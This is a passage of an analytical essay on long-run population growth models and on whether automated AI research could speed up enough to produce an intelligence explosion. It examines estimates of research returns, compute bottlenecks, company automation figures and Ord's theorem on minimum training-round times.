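Historians have to estimate the world's population in 10,000 BC because nobody counted it, and many of the data sets that appear to confirm one another have the same origin. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the sources. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used figures rely heavily on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. DeLong took his early population figures from Kremer, who, as Robin Hanson (2000) notes, took his from McEvedy and Jones as far back as 10,000 BC.

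DeLong's history of world output goes back a million years, but for most of that time there were no output figures, so he estimated output from population growth. He had noticed that population growth rose linearly with output per person between about 1850 and 1950, and he assumed the same relationship held in earlier times. A curve that fits his series is therefore partly fitting this assumption, and it can't count as separate evidence that the economy accelerated along with the population.

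Even with these weaknesses, the estimates show that population growth accelerated. The population took thousands of years to double in prehistory and about 40 years after 1960, and no plausible error in the ancient estimates could reverse that. The shape of the curve between those periods is much less certain, and so is any forecast that depends on it.

### One curve or several?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output as a combination of three exponential "modes" (hunting, farming and industry) rather than one curve that gradually speeds up. Within each mode, the economy doubles at regular intervals. Growth accelerates when a new mode takes over. In the 2000 version of the analysis, each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

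In a 1998 post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson put the economy's current doubling time at 15 years and suggested that a fourth, faster mode could begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. A hundredfold increase in speed would cut the current doubling time to about eight weeks.

These two descriptions lead to different expectations for AI. Hyperbolic growth gives people some warning because growth rates rise for a long time before they become extreme, whereas growth in separate modes can look steady until the next mode starts. But Hanson's forecast of a new mode extrapolates from only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the historical record doesn't show what would cause a third. AI is a reasonable candidate, but we need other evidence to think it will be the cause.

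A third approach keeps the single accelerating equation and adds random shocks to it. It treats plagues, wars and bursts of invention as noise around one long trend, and gives a range of possible dates for when the equation reaches infinity instead of a single day. This better reflects the uncertainty in rough data. However, random shocks should push growth above the trend about as often as below it, and world population growth has been below the hyperbolic trend for decades. That looks more like a change in the process than a series of random shocks.

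Yakovenko argues that the process had already changed once. He plotted 1 divided by the population from 10,000 BC to 2023, which gives a falling line with a clear bend, like the one Fermi's team used. Growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BC and then sped up slowly. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and the population only then entered the fast hyperbolic path that points to infinity in 2030, by his estimate. So the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues applied to two thousand years of history fits only about three centuries of it.

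Yakovenko dates the end of the hyperbolic period to around 2000, which seems too late even by his own formula. Without a correction for the slowdown, the formula gives about 8.5 billion people in 2000, roughly 40% more than there were. With the correction, he predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062. The current estimate of 8.3 billion is already above that peak. His World Bank data run slightly lower than the UN's, which may explain part of the gap, and he accepts that the peak could come a decade or two later. Still, his forecast shows that a formula can match three centuries of data and then miss within a few years.

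### Why the acceleration ended

Researchers disagree about when the acceleration ended, mainly because they measure it differently. Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist quoted by 24ur, says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. He says von Foerster's picture was correct but would soon stop being so. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) puts the change at around 1970, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap between the equation and the real population was evident by the late 1970s.

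There is less disagreement about the cause, which was a fall in birth rates. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive, not by making parents want more of them. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer. Contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change, and the 2025 paper on population crisis scenarios suggests that education may have as well. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut von Foerster had asked for, but it happened without a worldwide mechanism.

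In Kremer's simple model, extra income always leads to more people. In the twentieth century this relationship reversed, and families generally became smaller as countries grew richer. More people still led to more ideas, and more ideas to more output, but the loop failed at its last step because more output no longer led to more people. Von Foerster's equation could not have predicted this, because population size is the only thing that affects growth in it.

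Shortages of food or space did not end the acceleration. If they had, birth rates should have fallen first in the poorest countries, but they fell first in the richest. The population may already be too large for the Earth to support for long, as some ecologists argue, but that would not show that shortages caused the slowdown. Bradshaw (2026) estimates that the Earth may be able to maintain only about 2.5 billion people and argues that it cannot support today's population without major changes in how people use resources. The same study projects that the population could still grow to between 11.7 and 12.4 billion.

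Even if parents had kept having large families, the formula would soon have failed. By 2002 it required growth of 4% a year, about as fast as any large population has grown through births alone, and by 2020 it required 14%. The time people take to be born and grow up limits the speed of growth, and the population would have reached that limit long before running out of room. Yakovenko similarly argues that growth had to stop being hyperbolic once its characteristic time became as short as a human life.

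The formula is also least reliable near its end date, when it predicts an infinite population. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same hyperbola from a more general law of growth with positive feedback, but only as an approximation that holds while the feedback is weak and breaks down as the population gets large.

### Could AI repair the loop?

Some people argue that AI could restart the acceleration by taking over the role of population growth. For most of history, a society that produced more could feed more people, and some of those people had ideas that allowed it to produce still more. Modern economies instead turn extra output into higher living standards and machines. Machines such as tractors can do the work of many farm labourers, but they don't come up with new ideas.

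AI systems might make the growth rate rise again with the number of researchers, as it did before the 1960s. If a computer can do a researcher's work, money can buy more researchers without waiting for anyone to have children. More research raises output, and the extra output pays for more computers. For this to work, the systems would only have to do research about as well as people do and cost little enough that the economy could keep adding more of them.

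The argument examines the right part of the loop, but its success depends on several conditions that either did not hold for people after 1960 or that nobody has yet shown to hold for machines.

Someone has to keep spending the extra output on research. In a Malthusian world, extra output automatically went into population growth, because people with more food raised more children. With AI, companies, investors and governments decide how to spend it. They have a stronger reason to expand than modern parents do, because the profits from one AI researcher fund the next, while a child in a rich country costs its parents a lot. But profits can also go to shareholders, or to computers that serve customers instead of doing research. Those in charge could also decide to slow down, for safety or other reasons, long before they reach a physical limit, just as parents chose to have smaller families.

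AI systems also have to do nearly all of the work. Suppose people still have to do a fifth of every research project. Even if AI did the rest instantly and for free, each person could complete only five times as many projects as before. That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once. After that, progress would again depend on the number of human researchers, so the loop would still be broken.

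Kremer's model assumes that twice as many people have twice as many useful ideas, which is plausible when they live in different places and face different problems. For the same to be true of AI systems doing research, each new one must contribute something that the existing ones don't. A million copies of one system might often think of the same thing. Developers can give the copies different tasks and information, so this may be a minor problem, but the history of human population isn't evidence either way.

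The hardest condition to meet is that ideas must not become too difficult to find. Kremer's simple model assumes that an inventor's chance of improving technology by a given percentage stays the same however advanced the technology becomes. If the chance instead halved each time technology doubled, doubling the population would only offset the added difficulty, and the growth rate would stay constant. The exponent p would fall from 2 to 1, and the loop would produce ordinary exponential growth even though every link in it still held.

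Since 1960, population growth has slowed, but the number of researchers has kept rising because a larger share of people have gone into research. Economic growth in the richest countries still did not speed up. So the fall in birth rates can't fully explain why growth stopped accelerating, and AI researchers might run into the same difficulty unless their numbers grow much faster than those of human researchers ever did. This is why models of automated AI research focus on r, the returns to research effort.

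Ideas may not have been the main cause of the acceleration. Yakovenko attributes the jump around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels. In his account, more people extracted more fuel, which supported more people, and this gives the same kind of equation as Kremer's. We can't tell from the population curve alone which explanation is correct, but they have different implications for AI. If ideas drove the growth, adding artificial researchers could plausibly restart it. If cheap energy drove it, more researchers would help only to the extent that they could find more energy or do more with what they had.

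## Can AI research feed on itself strongly enough to speed up?

AI progress speeds up only if AI systems add to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. An equation from economics expresses this balance as a single number, r, which measures the returns to research effort. The threshold for r is 1, as it is for k in a reactor.

### How ideas grow

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Ord writes it this way:

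dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In a model of AI research, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

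The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0, a team of constant size raises software efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves every time efficiency doubles.

In ordinary industries, ideas clearly get harder to find. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, keeping progress in these fields at the same rate took substantially more research labour over time. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicate text from training data, which a developer can do only once.

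This evidence doesn't settle the question for AI, however, because better AI software can do the work of additional AI researchers. Agricultural research has to get new researchers from elsewhere, since better crops don't produce more crop scientists.

### Better software as population growth

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do. The number of automated researchers then depends on how many computers a company has and how much work its software gets out of each one. If C is the amount of compute, research labour is:

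L = C·A

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Better software therefore has the same effect as population growth in Kremer's model.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). In one set of research tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

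Substituting C·A for L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's stock of computers stays the same, δ·C^λ is a constant, and this is the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the workforce also doubles, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.74. But new ideas become harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 1.41. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by 23%, and the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 1, the growth rate would fall by 13% with each doubling. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives the p of 2 that roughly matched the human population.

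The derivation is exact only when A measures how efficiently a company can run a given AI system, but most data measure how efficiently a company can train one. More efficient training produces a more capable AI researcher, so using these data requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers that one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

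### Estimates of r

Over a period when software improves at a steady percentage rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, r is 1 if both double in the same time, and 2 if efficiency quadruples while effort doubles. Estimating r therefore requires both growth rates, which are hard to obtain.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most widely used estimates of r. It compares the number of papers published in a field, a rough measure of research effort, with existing estimates of how fast software in that field had improved. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models fall between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest.

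The uncertainty is large. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, and the intervals don't account for all the problems with the data. For instance, language models use a technique called residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision work that a count of language papers leaves out. The researchers also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, with no record of how it changed from year to year.

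Computer chess has much better records, because ratings track the strength of programs over time. In Tadepalli's table of published estimates, chess has an r of 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. The field with the best data therefore has the lowest estimate, which somewhat weakens the case for acceleration. But the true value for language models isn't necessarily below 1, since the fields may differ.

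Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of the papers. They put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1 (a tripling every year), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Compute gets about two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. With those weights, research effort grew at about 1.15, and r comes out at 0.96.

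The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Training runs grew enormously over the years the data cover, and some software improvements only help at large scale. If some of the measured software progress came from bigger computers, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues discuss both problems and still consider r above 1 likely enough to take seriously.

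### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if r stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth exponent p happens to be 1.39 as well.

With these values, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first one takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone is making training more efficient. The rest follows from repeated multiplication:

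| Doublings of efficiency | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Time since the start (months) | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, during the ninth doubling, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late, since the pace has not yet tripled after a year. The formula goes to infinity about two months after the tenfold mark, so the calculation relies on the equation close to where it must break down.

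The λ of 1.40 is odd because Jones defines λ as a measure of how much researchers get in each other's way, so it can't be higher than 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues describe λ in their supplementary materials only as the returns to scale on research labour, and don't explain the high value. In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill call estimates of this kind unrealistic and blame the lack of data, which makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. They hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

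Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio r = λ/β, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference λ − β and on the starting pace. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. By some estimates, software becomes three times as efficient each year, which means the first doubling takes 7.6 months. With that starting pace and the original exponents, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

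An r only slightly above 1 would make a much bigger difference. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, progress would become ten times as fast only after software had become a million times as efficient, which would take about three years. With r at 1.1, the same speedup would require software to improve by 11 orders of magnitude, nearly all the improvement that Forethought guesses is still possible. So even with r above 1, software could reach its limit before an intelligence explosion occurred.

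The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and a workforce of millions would presumably be faster from its first day.

### Experiments need computers

In the model so far, research takes only thought. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. If the number of researchers grows but the amount of compute doesn't, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

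In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. A standard economic formula gives compute the same share of the contribution to research, so extra labour has only a third of the effect it would have if compute grew with it. They therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.9 to 0.63 and puts all the central estimates below 1. By this rule, the original r would have to be above 3 for progress to speed up.

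That formula assumes researchers can always make up for missing compute to some extent, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. How well they can do this is probably the most important unknown about compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill report that labour can replace compute fairly easily if small experiments are good enough, but hardly at all if experiments have to be near the size of the largest training runs. In that case, a software-driven explosion would be impossible.

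More efficient software doesn't solve the problem in the second case. It reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also makes the largest models more powerful. If experiments have to keep pace with those models, researchers can still run only as many as before.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that work better at larger scales, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale. Josephson similarly found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to discover and check. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small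 ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right.

Even a severe shortage of compute would leave room for a large speed-up. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which labour is a poor substitute for compute. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most, so a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but the speed-up could still be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

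The factor of 30 depends heavily on one parameter, which measures how well labour can replace compute. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the post's value of −0.2 gives a maximum of 2^5, or 32, while −0.5 gives 4 and −1 gives 2. One objection to the most pessimistic values is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without yet halting progress.

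### Work that AI can't do

Progress would also depend on people again if AI still couldn't do some part of the research. This is a familiar problem in economics, where rapid progress in some tasks makes the slow ones a growing share of total cost.

Cunningham and colleagues show how using AI for AI research could produce a short spurt of progress. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that process ends up needing no compute. They expect AI to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less useful for inventing new kinds of model. AI systems might therefore become much better at narrow technical work without becoming much better at anything else.

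Jones's equation doesn't capture this because it includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli points out that if only numbers mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

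Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of the available computers on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on those tasks, but the tasks that people still have to do soon limit research. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but a fixed number of computers must be split among them. Progress accelerates only if the slower of the two improves fast enough.

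To estimate capability, Tadepalli used the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. These tasks vary in how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of these times that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. If people did half of the research today, they would do about 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

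In this model, progress can keep accelerating even though the human share never reaches zero, as long as that share shrinks quickly enough. According to Chan and colleagues, a separate analysis by Tom Davidson and colleagues also concludes that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each kind of progress. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations. This is somewhat surprising, because people who doubt that AI research will accelerate often stress what AI systems still can't do.

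The estimate for capability deserves less confidence. It assumes that METR's software and research tasks are a fair sample of AI research and that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length, but choosing what to work on doesn't have an obvious length. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether the bottleneck described by Ho and Whitfill would prevent an acceleration. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% of simulations that accelerated as a probability.

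Jones's equation is also harder to apply to very large workforces. Researchers have tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year, but an AI research workforce could grow a hundredfold within months or years. The equation puts no limit on how much work can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many Alec Radfords couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The time each round takes therefore limits the speed of progress, whatever the value of r.

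### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures show that AI systems are doing much more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then got short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used AI agents that could write and edit entire files. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

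A newer measure covers research more broadly. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

That is a very fast rise, but its direct effect on the speed of research is probably modest so far. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with their part of the work, so the overall speedup could be larger. If AI's share kept rising, the speedup would grow faster than the share, and at 90% research would be 10 times as fast.

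In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably finds these systems worth the cost, but the figure measures how much it uses them, not how much faster its research has become.

AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time when choosing the next step in a research project, compared with 50% for models from 2025. AI systems also generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But they often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

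### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to answer this. They ask how much a better AI system would have to add to the total research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation, when doubling efficiency would double the number of researchers. Today, people still do much of the work, so a better AI system adds less.

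They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Past models suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate a return to research of about 1, meaning that doubling research effort roughly doubles software efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would then have to roughly double research effort. They calculate that each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

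Comparing two Anthropic models helps estimate how close the companies are to a 15% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

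The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from people's own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Even these figures reflect how productive people feel, and research output also depends on compute, so it probably grew even more slowly.

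This is fairly good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but weak evidence about the next few years. The 9% is an average, and newer models seem to add more per point than older ones did. In METR's (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that AI has become much more useful to researchers, which would strengthen the loop. But it also means that research effort may now be growing much faster than before. Unless software progress has sped up to match, the return to research has fallen below 1, and each point of ability would have to add more than 15%.

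For now, better data would help more than better models. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress showed a sustained acceleration in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which no company has yet done in detail.

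Ho and Whitfill favour experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and measure each team's progress. Researchers could also check whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. The second test would address the disagreement about compute most directly, but it requires enough compute to train a frontier model, which very few organizations have.

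## How does the time each round takes limit the speed?

The calculations with r, the returns to research effort, treat AI progress as continuous, with every improvement helping researchers as soon as someone finds it. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, because a company has to train a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord argues that the length of these rounds largely determines whether growth could ever run to infinity, and that most models of automated research leave out this delay.

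He calls the length of a round its generation time, as physicists do for chain reactions. Population researchers use the same term for the average age at which parents have children, and in an epidemic it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

### Why a minimum round time rules out infinity

Suppose no round can take less than three months. Then at most 40 rounds fit into ten years. Each round adds a finite amount to a finite level of ability, so ability is still finite after ten years. The same reasoning works for any other period and any other minimum above zero.

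Larger gains don't change this. If each three-month round adds the square of the current ability A, and A starts at 1, then A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five rounds. After ten rounds it has 209 digits but is still finite. By contrast, the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time.

Growth in this example is faster than exponential because the percentage gain rises from 100% in the first round to 200% in the second and 600% in the third. In the smooth equations, only a few special formulas produce growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord shows that with rounds of fixed length, this kind of growth is the normal result whenever doubling A more than doubles the gain per round.

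The example also shows why doubling times can be misleading. In the fifth round, A doubles about every eight days on average, and the doubling time keeps falling toward zero. But each round still takes three months, so A never becomes infinite.

### Ord's theorem

Growth can become infinite only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n, and let ΔA_n be the amount that round n adds to A. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

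T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without bound

When the round times have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds fit in before a particular date. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The other condition is that the total gain grows without limit as the rounds continue. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before that date. Both are necessary because finitely many rounds can produce only a finite gain, and even infinitely many rounds leave A finite if their gains have a finite sum.

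Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. The imaginary machines that went from an ability of 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75 would never reach 2, however quickly they worked, because each gain is half the one before and the total gain stays below 1.

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. About 12,000 rounds would fit into the first 20 years, but the total time would grow without limit as rounds were added, so no finite period could hold infinitely many. If round n instead took 1/n² as long as the first, infinitely many rounds would fit into 3.3 years.

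### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4.

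The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Time taken, no floor | Done by year | Time taken, with floor | Done by year | Computer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2.00 | 2 years | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3.00 | 1 year | 3.00 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.50 | 6 months | 3.50 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 |
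| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 3.88 | 3 months | 4.00 | 32 |
| 10 | 34 hours | just under 4 | 3 months | 5.25 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | just under 4 | 3 months | 7.75 | about 1 million |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75, so nobody could tell from the speed of computers during the first four doublings that a floor was coming. After that, speeds in the version with a floor grow exponentially, rising sixteenfold every year. The length of the floor sets the final pace. A three-month floor is an eighth of the initial two-year doubling time, so progress ends up eight times as fast as it began. A one-month floor would make it 24 times as fast.

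Solomonoff's own figures were less dramatic. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that a halving would take two years once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the research community. His equations reached infinity anywhere from under 5 to over 21 years after the starting point, depending on how much money people spent on AI computers each year. Like Ord, he didn't take the infinity literally, but he did take seriously the result that the research community would be 100 times as large within about 11 years.

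The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same behaviour in a smooth model. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, computer speed in the model reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from one doubling every two years, that would take about 2.9 years instead of the 4 years in the table, because each gain speeds up research immediately rather than at the end of a round. A weaker feedback loop also reaches infinity, but takes longer. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), a growth exponent of 1.1 takes ten times as long as an exponent of 2.

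### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to have several phases.

At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, each round takes less time, so the growth rate climbs and progress is faster than exponential. The rounds then approach their minimum length. If each round still improves AI by about the same percentage, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Eventually AI nears some ceiling on its abilities and progress slows.

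The version of Solomonoff's example with a floor follows this path, except that it has no ceiling. If computers could become at most about a million times as fast as at the start, growth would begin to level off around year 7. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, the same gain would take 40 years.

A minimum round time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but the growth that remains possible depends on how much each round adds. Progress follows the fast exponential only if each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added only a fixed amount, progress would settle into a straight line. If the percentage gain kept rising, as in the example with squares, progress would keep accelerating even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

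### How long real rounds take

The loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds to decades. The quickest change the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions. An AI system can redesign that software in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

In post-training, developers further train a model that has finished its main training, for example by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve the same model this way instead of waiting for a new one, though they say it is unclear how far this can go.

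The main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies would reach that length around 2027. An earlier paper, *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

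Training runs have a maximum useful length because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of this trade-off, the best length for a run is 1 divided by the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips give 35% more computation per dollar, the combined rate is about 1.4 a year (the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35), which makes the best length 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month, so acceleration would give companies a reason to shorten their runs.

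They could do so by using efficiency gains to save time. If better software halves the computation needed for a given model, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled if models didn't need retraining, and about six times if they did, because one doubling would go into halving the training time. Acceleration would then take only about 20% longer.

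That estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter and can continue to do so. The same note includes a simple simulation of a more abrupt case, in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Capabilities go to infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days instead, retraining roughly doubles the time. Neither version sets a minimum length for a run, and by Ord's theorem any minimum would remove the infinity.

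Retraining time also affects the calculation in which research becomes ten times as fast within 17 months. In that calculation, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes about two weeks, much less than a frontier training run takes now. The last few doublings could happen on that schedule only if training had become far shorter, each new model brought several doublings at once, or most of the gains no longer required a new model.

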